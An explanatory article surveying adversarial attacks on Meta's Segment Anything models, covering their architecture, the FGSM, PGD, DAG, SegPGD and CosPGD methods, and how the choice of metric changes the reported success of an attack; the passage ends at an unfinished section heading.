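# Adversarial attacks on the Segment Anything Model's image encoder, and how attacking segmentation differs from attacking classification

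## The Segment Anything Model and adversarial examples

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a neural network for image segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an object. Meta published it in April 2023, followed by SAM2, which also handles video, in 2024 and SAM3, which also accepts short text descriptions, in 2025. The user supplies an image and a *prompt*, such as a click on a dog or a box around it, and the model returns a mask that marks each pixel as part of the object or not. Like other neural networks, SAM can fail on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly to make the model give a wrong output. Most of the theory of adversarial examples comes from work on image classifiers, which give one label for a whole picture. SAM instead outputs a value for every pixel, and these values depend on a prompt the attacker may never see.

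### From image to mask

Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, split SAM into a heavy image encoder, a small prompt encoder and a small mask decoder.

The image encoder does nearly all of the model's computation. Software first rescales the photograph so that its longer side measures 1,024 pixels and pads the shorter side to match. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into square patches and mixes information between them layer by layer. Each patch measures 16 by 16 pixels, so the input becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the encoder outputs a vector of 256 numbers for each cell. This grid of 4,096 vectors, called the *image embedding*, is the only information about the picture that the decoder receives. Most layers mix information only within windows of 14 by 14 cells, but four layers, spaced evenly through the network, mix it across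 the whole image. A change to pixels in one corner can therefore alter the vectors in the opposite corner.

The prompt encoder turns the user's input into vectors of the same length. A point becomes the sum of a vector that encodes its position and a learned vector that marks it as foreground (part of the object) or background. A box becomes two vectors, one for its top-left corner and one for its bottom-right corner. If the prompt is a rough mask, the prompt encoder shrinks it to the 64 by 64 grid and adds it to the image embedding cell by cell.

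The mask decoder then combines the two in two rounds of attention, the operation by which one set of vectors draws information from another. In each round the prompt vectors draw on the image embedding, and afterwards the image embedding draws on the prompt vectors, so the grid itself comes to carry information about the click. The decoder enlarges this grid to 256 by 256 locations with 32 numbers each. From the prompt side it computes one vector $w$, also of 32 numbers. The score at location $u$ is the dot product of $w$ with the features $z(u)$ found there:

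$$s(u) = w \cdot z(u)$$

After the software resizes this map to fit the image, every pixel with a score above zero (a probability above one half) belongs to the mask, and the rest are background. To remove a pixel from a mask, an attacker has to push its score from positive to negative, and a pixel that scores 0.3 needs a much smaller push than one that scores 9.

A single click is often ambiguous, since a point on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it. For one click, SAM therefore produces three candidate masks, which often correspond to a whole object, a part and a subpart. SAM also estimates the quality of each mask by predicting its IoU, the area where the mask and the object overlap divided by the area of their union. By default, it selects the mask with the highest predicted IoU. When the user gives several prompts, the ambiguity mostly disappears and SAM returns one mask.

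The encoder runs once per image, before any prompt arrives, and the software keeps the embedding and reuses it. Mintun and colleagues chose this arrangement for speed. The decoder needs less than 1% of the encoder's computation, and with the embedding in hand a new prompt takes about 50 milliseconds in a web browser on an ordinary processor. In the automatic mode, which produced the 1.1 billion masks of SAM's public training set, the software lays a regular grid of 32 by 32 points over the picture and answers all 1,024 prompts from the same embedding. It then throws out duplicates and masks with a low quality estimate. (The full procedure adds 20 zoomed-in crops, which need embeddings of their own.)

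The Segment Anything Model reuses one image embedding for every prompt. If a change to the image corrupts that embedding, the decoder must use the corrupted version for every later prompt, because it has no access to the pixels wherever the user clicks.

### What SAM2 and SAM3 add

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extends the design to video by adding a memory. Its image encoder is a different network that works at several resolutions, but it still processes each frame without regard to prompts. Before the frame's features reach the decoder, a step called memory attention combines them with stored features from recent frames and from frames the user clicked on, and with object pointers, which are compact vectors that summarise the tracked object. After each frame the model stores its prediction in the memory, so a bad mask in one frame can influence the next. Because an object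 in a video may pass behind something, SAM 2 also predicts whether the object is visible. On a still image the memory is empty and SAM 2 behaves like SAM.

SAM3 changes the task. A click in SAM picks out one object, whereas in SAM3 a short noun phrase, or an example box drawn around one instance, picks out every matching object in the picture. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a detector that proposes many candidates, each with a box, a mask and a score for how well it matches the phrase. Whether a concept appears at all often depends on the context of the whole scene, while the outline of one instance is a local matter. The two jobs pull against each other, and Carion and colleagues therefore gave the first to a separate component, the presence token, which makes a single estimate for the whole image. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption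 for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, write the final score of candidate $i$ as

$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\cdot\sigma(p)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the candidate's own raw score, $p$ is the raw presence score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The software keeps candidates whose final score exceeds a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.5. Suppose a candidate scores 0.9 by itself. With a presence score of 0.95 its final score is 0.86 and it stays. If the presence score drops to 0.4, the final score is 0.36 and the candidate goes, however accurate its mask. So does every other candidate, since none can then score above 0.4. The same gate appears at the level of pixels in *CoCo-SAM3* (2026), a work on labelling whole scenes, which treats SAM3's output for a concept as one score map over the image plus one presence score.

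SAM3 still processes the image separately from the prompt. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that its encoder processes each image once and produces features that do not depend on the prompt. The detector and the video tracker share these features, and the text comes in only after the image is encoded.

### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

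*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) posed the problem as a search for the smallest change $r$ that moves a classifier $f$ from its answer on image $x$ to a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value within the valid range, here from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Later work mostly turns the problem round, fixing how much the attacker may change and then looking for the greatest damage within that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this version the standard one for classifiers, and Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, write out its counterpart for SAM. With a limit on the change to each pixel value, it reads

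$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta,P),\,f(x,P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^{w\times h\times c}$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $\delta$ is the perturbation (the change to the image), and $w$, $h$ and $c$ are the image's width, height and number of colour channels. The loss $L$ grows as the mask for the perturbed image departs from the mask for the clean image. Attacks on SAM usually use the clean image's mask as the reference because SAM has no labels, whereas a classifier attack would compare the output with the correct label.

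The number $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. The notation $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, so the constraint limits how far each value may move but not how many values move. An attacker may change every one of the roughly 3.1 million values in a 1,024 by 1,024 colour image by up to $\epsilon$. Budgets in this literature are written as fractions of 255 because ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The smallest step such a file can hold is 1/255, and 8/255 is about 3% of the range. Croce and Hein judge changes of up to 4/255 invisible in the large majority of cases. The budget only approximates what a person would notice, and Mądry and colleagues call for better measures of visual similarity.

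*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes matter. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$, then moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input's change stays the same. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels itself out. If all the weights have equal magnitude, its typical effect is only $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, which is about 1,800 times smaller for 3.1 million inputs. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the explanation to apply, because designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train.

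Their argument leads directly to an attack, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). The gradient $\nabla_x L$ tells, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. FGSM computes it once and moves every value by the whole budget in the harmful direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

One large step relies on a gradient that held only at the starting point. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

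$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the budget, or the valid range, back to the nearest permitted one. (The name speaks of descent because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

If a colour value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8/255, FGSM changes it to 108 for a gradient of +0.02 and to 92 for a gradient of −0.0004, because it uses only the gradient's sign. With a step of 2/255 and a positive gradient, PGD first moves the value to 102. It then recomputes the gradient on the changed image and moves to 104 or back to 100, depending on the new sign. If the sign stays positive, the value reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. A value that starts at 252 can rise only to 255, the top of the scale.

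*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) had already used an iterative attack of this kind, with steps of one brightness level. *Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attacked SAM using settings common in work on classifiers, with a budget of 8/255 and, for PGD, ten steps of 2/255.

PGD's reputation rests largely on an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But their networks classified handwritten digits and small photographs, and the loss depended on a single label per image. The conjecture may not hold for a segmentation loss that sums over a million pixels.

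In an attack on SAM, the gradient has to pass from the mask back through the decoder and encoder to the image pixels. Thresholding the mask scores at zero would block the gradient, because a tiny change in a score almost never changes a pixel's label. Attacks therefore use the scores before thresholding. Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through the encoder, which takes far more compute than the decoder. Additional prompts can share these encoder passes, so including them in the loss adds little compute.

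### Kinds of attack

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute its gradients. This assumption is realistic for SAM, though generous for many commercial models. Meta released SAM and SAM2 under a permissive open licence, and its *facebook/sam3* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers SAM3 to people who give their contact details and accept the conditions.

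An attacker without access to the target model can compute the perturbation on another model, the *surrogate model*, and hope that it also works on the target. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the usual form, in which the attacker trains the surrogate and needs no further information about the target's parameters. An adversarial example *transfers* when it succeeds on something other than what it was made for. For classifiers, this is usually another network, but for SAM it can also be another prompt. Even an attacker who has all of SAM's weights may therefore face a transfer problem, because the image has to be perturbed before a user clicks on it to prompt the model.

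Attacks also differ in their aim. An *untargeted* attack on a classifier succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if it outputs the label the attacker chose. Against SAM, an untargeted attack tries to ruin or remove the mask, and a targeted attack tries to make the model produce a particular mask. In the formulas, the targeted attack replaces the clean mask with the desired one and lowers the loss instead of raising it, so the step has a minus sign.

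All the formulas so far produce an *image-specific* perturbation, which the attacker must compute afresh for each picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that for classifiers one fixed pattern can serve for most natural images. To find a *universal perturbation*, the attacker adds up the loss over a set of training images and looks for the single $\delta$ that raises the total:

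$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i+\delta)$$

A universal perturbation is harder to optimise than one made for a single image, since the same pattern has to work on many images. Once it is found, the attacker only has to add it to each image and needs no further access to the model. This makes the attack practical for material such as live video, which arrives too fast to optimise a new perturbation each time. For SAM3, Wang and colleagues define a universal perturbation as one shared by all images and all text prompts.

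### Why the encoder matters beyond SAM

Mintun and colleagues designed SAM as a component for larger systems. For example, a cat detector can pass its boxes to SAM as prompts, and SAM then outlines the cats. Other developers retrain parts of the model for their own fields. Ravi and colleagues list work built on SAM in medical imaging, remote sensing and camouflaged object detection, and Zhou and colleagues add autonomous driving. Meta uses the newest generation in its own products. According to ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] '샘 3.1' 꺼낸 메타, 멀티모달 승부수…비전 AI '속도·비용' 장벽 낮췄다* (2026), SAM3 helps Facebook Marketplace shoppers place furniture in a virtual room, and Meta planned to bring it to Instagram video editing.

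Few of these developers could train such an encoder. Mintun and colleagues trained SAM on 256 graphics processors, and downloading and adapting the result is much cheaper. The adapted systems may inherit a weakness in the encoder along with its useful features. An attacker who has no access to a hospital's private segmentation model can still download the public encoder it started from, which is a far closer surrogate than attackers of classifiers usually have. How much of the weakness survives depends on how much the later training changed the encoder's weights.

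## What counts as a successful attack on a mask

An attack on a classifier either changes the label or leaves it alone, so a study can report the share of images on which the label changed. A mask can be wrong by any amount, from a few missing pixels along one edge to three quarters of the object, so a study has to choose how much error counts as success. SAM's masks also carry no class label, so an attacker can only change which pixels belong to the mask. In labelled segmentation, where a model gives every pixel a class such as "road" or "car", an attacker can also keep a car's outline intact and change its class to "road".

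### The goals open to an attacker

The simplest goal is *removal*, where the user clicks on a dog and gets an empty or nearly empty mask. *Enlargement* spreads the mask over the background, up to the whole picture. An attacker can also *move* the mask, so it keeps its shape but no longer covers the object. The most demanding goal is a *chosen mask*, where the attacker decides in advance, pixel by pixel, what SAM should return.

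Inversion combines removal with enlargement, since the object becomes background and its surroundings become the mask. *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model* (2024) tested this on 100 photographs from SAM's training data, each showing one person. The system turned the user's text into a bounding box for SAM, and the experimenters kept that box fixed during the attack so that any failure would come from SAM. In *DarkSAM*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) pursue the same goal with a universal perturbation.

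Some attackers want to affect only part of an image. Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, hide the contents of a chosen rectangle from SAM, wherever in it the user clicks. In their opening example, SAM can no longer segment a corgi, while the regions outside the rectangle are unaffected. However, their score uses only clicks inside the rectangle, so it does not measure how well segmentation outside it is preserved.

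An attack is harder to notice when it leaves the surroundings unchanged. Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, observed that attacks on labelled segmentation often damage so much of the output that they are easy to spot. They built attacks that make an object disappear into its surroundings, insert fake labels or move an object, while trying to preserve every other label.

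### Attack-SAM: pushing the scores down

*Attack-SAM*, the first study of adversarial examples against SAM, took removal as its basic goal. To remove a mask, the attacker has to make the scores $s(u)$ of its pixels negative. Zhang and colleagues wanted a loss that penalises high scores more than low ones and pushes scores well below zero, because a pixel at −0.1 could easily slip back into the mask. They started with the squared distance to −10, a value around which background pixels often lie:

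$$L_{\text{MSE}}=\sum_u \big(s(u)+10\big)^2$$

The attacker minimises this sum. A pixel that scores 6 contributes 256 to it and a pixel at −3 contributes 49, so the pixels with the highest scores influence the optimisation most. But a pixel at −14 contributes 16, and the only way to reduce that contribution is to raise its score, which does nothing to remove the mask. Each colour value in the image affects many scores at once, and its gradient sums the contributions from all of them. The contributions from pixels whose scores are already too low therefore partly cancel those that would lower the scores of pixels still in the mask.

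The clipped version, which Zhang and colleagues call ClipMSE, treats every score below −10 as if it were exactly −10:

$$L_{\text{Clip}}=\sum_u \big(\max(s(u),-10)+10\big)^2$$

The pixel at −14 now contributes nothing and has no gradient, while the pixels at 6 and −3 contribute as before. (The pixel at −3 has already left the mask, so the attack still spends some effort on widening its margin.)

Zhang and colleagues picked image-and-click pairs at random, attacked each with a budget of 8/255 and computed the IoU between the masks before and after the attack. They averaged this over all pairs to get the mIoU, which is 1 by construction when there is no attack. After a single FGSM step, the mIoU was 0.487 with the plain squared error and 0.481 with the clipped loss. After ten PGD steps, it was 0.164 with the plain loss and 0.049 with the clipped loss. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near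 tie after one step to the fact that a single step can hardly push a score below −10, so clipping has little to change. Over ten steps, more scores fall below −10, and the plain loss starts pulling them back.

Shen and colleagues later reran the method on the smallest of SAM's three encoders, using 200 images from SA-1B, SAM's public training set. They attacked the centre of a rectangle and then clicked at a random point inside it, which is a somewhat harder test. The mIoU was 20.6% at a budget of 2/255, 10.5% at 4/255, 4.3% at 8/255 and 3.7% at 16/255. The 8/255 result is close to the original one, and doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered the mIoU by only 0.6 percentage points.

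Removing a mask also looks easier in this setting than it would be in practice, because the attacker knows where the user will click. Zhang and colleagues' attacks were less successful in side experiments that used other clicks or adversarial examples made on a classifier.

### Masks of the attacker's choosing

To enlarge a mask, Zhang and colleagues replaced the target of −10 with a positive one and clipped scores above the target instead of below it. In their example, one random click then produced a mask covering the entire image. Since perturbations could both remove and add mask area, they next tried to produce particular masks.

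They first copied an existing mask to a new position, or moved it there. Moving was harder because the attack also had to erase the original. They did the same with the mask flipped horizontally or vertically. Next they made a click on a dog return a circle or a square at a random position. They also used masks from other clicks in the same photograph and from other photographs as targets, so that, for example, a click on a dog returned the outline of a cow.

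In one of these pictures, the target was a mask of a person's legs. The legs appeared, but part of the dog stayed in the mask. Zhang and colleagues also report small patches of noise where they wanted no mask. They show all of these results as example pictures, without a score, so the experiments establish that the method can produce a chosen mask but not how often it produces a good one.

*Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (Zheng, Zhang and Hao, 2023) measures success at this goal by the IoU between the mask SAM returns for the attacked image and a target mask taken from a second photograph. A high value therefore means success, and the attack reached 75.7% on 100 images when it had access to the model. At that score, the masks match well but still differ visibly. If all the error were extra pixels, they would cover an area about a third the size of the target.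 The score also needs a baseline, because large masks overlap by chance. Two independently placed masks that each cover half of a picture have an IoU of about one third.

Zhang and colleagues compare mask removal to an untargeted attack on a classifier. The comparison is a little loose, because the removal loss pushes SAM towards one particular output, the empty mask.

### How the measure changes the verdict

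*Pixel accuracy* is the share of pixels on which two masks agree. It is easy to understand and misleading for small objects. Take an image of 100 by 100 pixels with an object of 20 by 20, so 400 of the 10,000 pixels belong to the correct mask. An attack that erases 300 of them leaves 9,700 pixels correct. Pixel accuracy is still 97%, while the IoU is 100 divided by 400, or 25%. The same arithmetic for other kinds of damage gives:

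| What the attack does to the mask | Pixel accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Erases 300 of its 400 pixels | 97% | 25% |
| Erases it completely | 96% | 0% |
| Moves it 10 pixels sideways | 96% | 33% |
| Moves it 20 pixels sideways | 92% | 0% |
| Grows it evenly to 40 by 40 pixels | 88% | 25% |
| Spreads it over the whole image | 4% | 4% |

By pixel accuracy, a model that misses the object can score higher than one that finds it but draws the mask too large. IoU avoids this by ignoring the pixels that both masks label as background. But it gives the same 25% to a mask that shrank to a quarter of its size and one that grew to four times its size, and the same 0% to an empty mask and one beside the object. Zhang and colleagues count removal as successful when the mask is empty or at least much smaller than before. The area of the remaining mask would measure this more directly than their mIoU,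 which would fall just as far if the masks had moved.

A mean IoU also hides how the damage is spread, since 0.05 could come from masks that all kept a twentieth of their area, or from an attack that erased 95 masks out of 100 and left five untouched. *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* (2024) therefore reports mIoU beside two success rates, which use IoU cut-offs of 50% and 10%. The three measures can rank attacks differently. Perturbations computed on SAM-L, the version with the middle-sized encoder, lowered mIoU to 55.4% on SAM-L itself and 61.7% on the smaller SAM-B, so the attack seems to have worked better on SAM-L. At the 50% cut-off, however, the success rate was higher on SAM-B (35.7%, against 28.5% on SAM-L), while at the 10% cut-off it was higher on SAM-L (15.5%, against 13.5% on SAM-B).

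Object size also affects the score. Some studies pool all the pixels of a class before computing IoU, so a large object outweighs many small ones. Suppose one bird covers 90,000 pixels and keeps 90% of its mask under attack, while nine birds of 1,000 pixels each vanish. Pooling the pixels gives an IoU of 82%, whereas averaging over the ten birds gives 9%. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) warns of this bias towards large objects, particularly for driving and medical images, where small objects can be critical. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found cases in which attacks on models trained to withstand them deleted small birds completely, while a large one survived much better. Some models in that study looked fairly robust by pixel accuracy but had very low mIoU.

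Papers differ in how they calculate mIoU. Zhang and colleagues average over image-and-click pairs. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), which attacks SAM2, and Zhou and colleagues, who attack SAM3, define mIoU as an average over object categories. If nine cars each have an IoU of 10% after an attack and one dog has 90%, the average over masks is 18% and the average over categories is 50%.

### Which mask to compare with

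IoU compares two masks, so its meaning depends on what the attacked mask is compared with. Zhang and colleagues use SAM's own mask for the clean image. Shen and colleagues do the same, although they call the clean mask "ground truth", a term that usually means a human annotation. Croce and Hein did use human annotations. They took 589 masks from 100 images in the ADE20K dataset and gave SAM one click for each. Before any attack, SAM's masks had an mIoU of only 59.9% with these annotations.

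Comparing the attacked mask with SAM's clean mask measures how much the perturbation changed the output, while comparing it with an annotation measures how accurate the output is. A perturbation can change the mask substantially and make it more accurate. Suppose the annotator outlined a whole person, covering 400 pixels, and SAM's clean response to a click is the person's shirt, covering 240 of those pixels. The clean mask's IoU with the annotation is 60%. If a perturbation makes SAM return the whole person, the IoU with the annotation rises to 100%, while the IoU with the clean mask is 60%. A study that uses the clean mask as its reference would record a large loss, even though the new mask matches the annotation perfectly.

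For this reason, a ranking across studies means little. At 8/255, Attack-SAM reduced mIoU from 100% to 4.9%, and Croce and Hein reduced it from 59.9% to 7.3%. Attack-SAM also relied on knowing the click, while Croce and Hein attacked without one, and the two studies used different images and numbers of steps. Dividing each result by its starting value would correct for only one of these differences.

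SAM's mIoU before any attack depends on the data and the prompt. In *DarkSAM*, Zhou and colleagues measured values from 50.7%, for click prompts on street scenes, to 89.4%, for box prompts on SA-1B. SAM itself produced the reference masks in SA-1B, which may partly explain the high score there.

IoU also varies with the box a user draws, even when the image is unchanged. *BREPS* (2026) compared boxes from 50 users and found wide variation for the same object with both SAM and SAM2.1. Tests that use only perfectly tight boxes overestimate the quality that users get. A drop of a few points under attack may therefore be no larger than the difference in IoU between two users' boxes, though a drop to 5% is hard to explain by the choice of box.

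### Hard cases

An attack might make SAM return the legs of a nearby person when the user clicks on a dog. This mask has zero IoU with the clean mask, just as an empty mask would. By Zhang and colleagues' criterion, the attack has failed to remove the mask, because the mask is not much smaller. But the result may be worse for the user than an empty mask, which is an obvious error, because a neat outline of the wrong object can go unnoticed in an automatic system. Mintun and colleagues call a mask *valid* if it is a reasonable answer for at least one object that the prompt could refer to. A click on the dog cannot refer to the person's legs, so by this definition the mask is invalid and the attack has succeeded.

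The same definition gives the opposite result when an attack switches SAM's mask between the shirt and the person. Both masks are valid answers to a click on the shirt, so the attack has changed SAM's output without making it wrong. This may take little effort, because the perturbation only has to change which of SAM's three candidate masks gets the highest quality estimate.

Mintun and colleagues met this problem when they tested SAM without any attack. Because annotations rarely list every valid mask, automatic scores for a single click are unreliable. SAM's top-ranked mask scored higher than the mask from RITM, an earlier click-based model, on 16 of 23 datasets. When they instead scored whichever of SAM's three masks best fitted the annotation, which they call the "oracle" result, SAM scored higher on all 23. Human raters also preferred SAM's masks on datasets where its IoU was lower than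 RITM's.

The same oracle test could be applied to attacks. If one of the three candidate masks for the attacked image still fits the object, the perturbation has damaged the ranking but left a good mask available. Croce and Hein scored only the candidate with the highest quality estimate, so some of the loss they measured could come from changes in the ranking. Their pictures for box prompts, which are less ambiguous, suggest that these changes explain only a small part of the loss. The masks in those pictures were often almost empty, covered everything in the box except the object, or spilled over the box's edge.

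Finally, a perturbation may leave a mask correct and lower only its predicted IoU, the model's estimate of the mask's quality. With a single click, this does no harm unless another candidate mask then scores higher. In automatic mode, it can remove the mask from the output, because masks with low scores are discarded. Mintun and colleagues, for example, discarded every mask with a predicted IoU below 88% when they generated SA-1B. SAM3's presence score is a similar weak point.

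A second filter in the same procedure tests stability. The software draws each mask twice, once with every pixel that scores above −1 and once with every pixel above +1, and keeps the mask only if the two versions have an IoU of at least 95%. Suppose an object has 400 pixels that score above +1, and the attacker lowers 24 of them to 0.5 while the background stays far below −1. All 400 pixels still belong to the mask because their scores are positive. But the two versions now have 400 and 376 pixels, which gives an IoU of 94%, so the software discards the whole mask.

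The filters can also make one kind of damage look like another. Mintun and colleagues dropped masks that covered 95% or more of the image, so a completely successful enlargement attack would look like removal. They also deleted isolated patches of fewer than 100 pixels, which would remove some of the noise that Zhang and colleagues saw around their chosen masks. When SAM's automatic mode leaves part of an attacked picture unmasked, as it often does in Croce and Hein's examples, the decoder may have produced nothing there, or a filter may have rejected a usable mask. To find out which, a tester has to look at the candidate masks before the software filters them.

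## Fooling many pixels with one perturbation

Attackers use PGD to change a classifier's single decision about an image. In *semantic segmentation*, where a network gives every pixel one class from a fixed list, one perturbation has to change the decisions at all the pixels, and an ordinary picture has 100,000 or more. PGD can do this, but much of its optimization goes to pixels that are already misclassified. Researchers identified this problem and developed most of the remedies on semantic segmentation networks. The same problem applies to SAM, which labels every pixel as object or background.

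### How wrong pixels take over the gradient

For pixel $a$, a segmentation network computes a score $u_{ak}$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $p_{ak}$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y_a$:

$$L_a=-\log p_{ay_a}=-u_{ay_a}+\log\sum_k e^{u_{ak}}$$

Its derivative with respect to a score is $p_{ak}-1$ for the correct class and $p_{ak}$ for every other class. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the summed loss with respect to the image:

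$$\nabla_x\sum_a L_a=\sum_a\Big[-(1-p_{ay_a})\,\nabla_x u_{ay_a}+\sum_{k\neq y_a}p_{ak}\,\nabla_x u_{ak}\Big]$$

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1-p_{ay_a}$, which we can call the pixel's *pull*, so both parts of the bracket grow with the pull. A misclassified pixel whose true class has probability 0.01 has a pull of 0.99, about ten times the pull of 0.1 for a correctly classified pixel whose true class has probability 0.9.

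Suppose an attack on 100,000 pixels has brought 80,000 of them down to 0.01, while the other 20,000 are still correct at 0.9. The fooled pixels have a combined pull of 79,200 and the correct ones a combined pull of 2,000. Wherever the two groups call for opposite changes to a colour value, the fooled pixels will usually determine the sign of PGD's step, although changing them further gains nothing. (The comparison is rough, because a pixel's effect also depends on how strongly its scores respond to the image.)

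In segmentation, an attack's loss can keep rising while the output stays the same, because the loss includes pixels that are already fooled. If a fooled pixel's true-class probability drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, its loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but its label is as wrong as before. An attack on a classifier avoids this problem because its loss has a single term, and the attacker can stop once the label is wrong. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tracked correctly and wrongly classified pixels separately during an attack and found that the loss of the wrong pixels dominated the total. The paper therefore judges an attack's progress by the share of misclassified pixels instead of the loss.

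### Setting fooled pixels aside

Early work reused classification attacks without changing the loss. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) tried to hide every pedestrian in street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They built the target from the network's own output by giving each person pixel the class of the nearest non-person pixel. An iterative sign attack towards this target, with a perturbation budget of about 10/255, hid over 85% of the person pixels and preserved the predicted class of over 97% of the rest. Most pixels already had the class the attacker wanted, so this attack had to change far fewer predictions than one that aims to make the whole picture wrong.

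For that larger goal, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, proposed Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). The attacker first assigns every class a random wrong counterpart, so that in one picture all dog pixels might have to become train pixels. At each step, DAG finds the set $T$ of pixels that are still correct and lowers

$$\sum_{a\in T}\big(u_{ay_a}-u_{ay'_a}\big)$$

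where $y'_a$ is the wrong class assigned to pixel $a$. A pixel leaves the sum as soon as the network misclassifies it. The sum also uses raw scores, without softmax, so every remaining pixel has the same pull, whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.999. DAG scales each step so that its largest change is half a brightness level, adds the steps up, and stops after 200 of them or when no correct pixel is left.

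On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of photographs with 20 object classes, DAG lowered the mIoU of the segmentation network FCN from 65.5% to 4.1%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the perturbation before adding it to the images, the mIoU was still 65.5%, so the damage came from the pattern of the noise, not the amount. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the network dates from 2015 and DAG has no fixed perturbation budget, although its perturbations stayed small.

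DAG has a weakness of its own. Once a pixel leaves the sum, nothing keeps it wrong, and later steps that target other pixels can make it correct again. Gu and colleagues saw this reversion in their experiments. Their remedy, SegPGD, keeps both groups in the loss and changes the balance between them as the attack proceeds:

$$L=\frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{a\ \text{correct}}L_a+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{a\ \text{wrong}}L_a,\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

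Here $N$ is the number of pixels, $t$ the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. In a ten-step attack, $\lambda$ starts at 0, so the first step ignores misclassified pixels, as DAG does. By the last step $\lambda$ is 0.45 and the two groups count almost equally, which keeps the misclassified pixels from reverting. Gu and colleagues also tried two curved schedules, which worked about as well, and fixed values of $\lambda$, which worked less well. In a single-step attack they leave out the misclassified pixels, since there are no later steps in which those pixels could revert.

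### A gradual weight

SegPGD treats a pixel as either right or wrong. If the probability of the correct class slips from just above that of its nearest rival to just below it, the pixel's weight jumps, and the direction of the next step may jump with it. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replace the two groups with a continuous weight, the cosine of the angle between the vector of predicted probabilities $p_a$ and the vector $e_{y_a}$, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere:

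$$L=\sum_a \cos(p_a,e_{y_a})\,L_a,\qquad \cos(p_a,e_{y_a})=\frac{p_{ay_a}}{\|p_a\|_2}$$

With two classes, a correctly classified pixel that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.99, and a misclassified pixel that gives it 0.01 gets a weight of 0.01. If we hold these weights constant during a step, the pulls become 0.10 and 0.01, so the correct pixel now counts ten times as much as the wrong one. The weight also works for tasks where answers aren't simply right or wrong, such as estimating each pixel's motion between two video frames. SegPGD has no direct equivalent for such tasks.

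Agnihotri and colleagues compared the three attacks on DeepLabV3, a widely used segmentation network, using VOC images, a budget of about 8/255 and 100 steps. PGD reduced mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost 0%. One of their pictures shows why the results differ. PGD and SegPGD made the network label most of the image as a single class, so the one region where that class was correct stayed correct, whereas CosPGD changed that region too.

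The number of attack steps can also affect which model looks more robust. With three steps of SegPGD, PSPNet appeared more robust than DeepLabV3, but with five or more, DeepLabV3 appeared more robust. With CosPGD, DeepLabV3 already appeared more robust after three steps.

A later paper, *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023), did not reproduce CosPGD's advantage. It ran each attack for 300 steps on six models, with three perturbation budgets per model, and SegPGD was at least as strong as CosPGD in all 18 cases. On an undefended VOC model at a budget of 1/255, SegPGD reduced mIoU to 4.2% and CosPGD reduced it to 8.1%. The two studies used different networks, budgets and step counts, so which attack is stronger may depend on the setting. A score from only one of them is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

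### Bounded and masked losses

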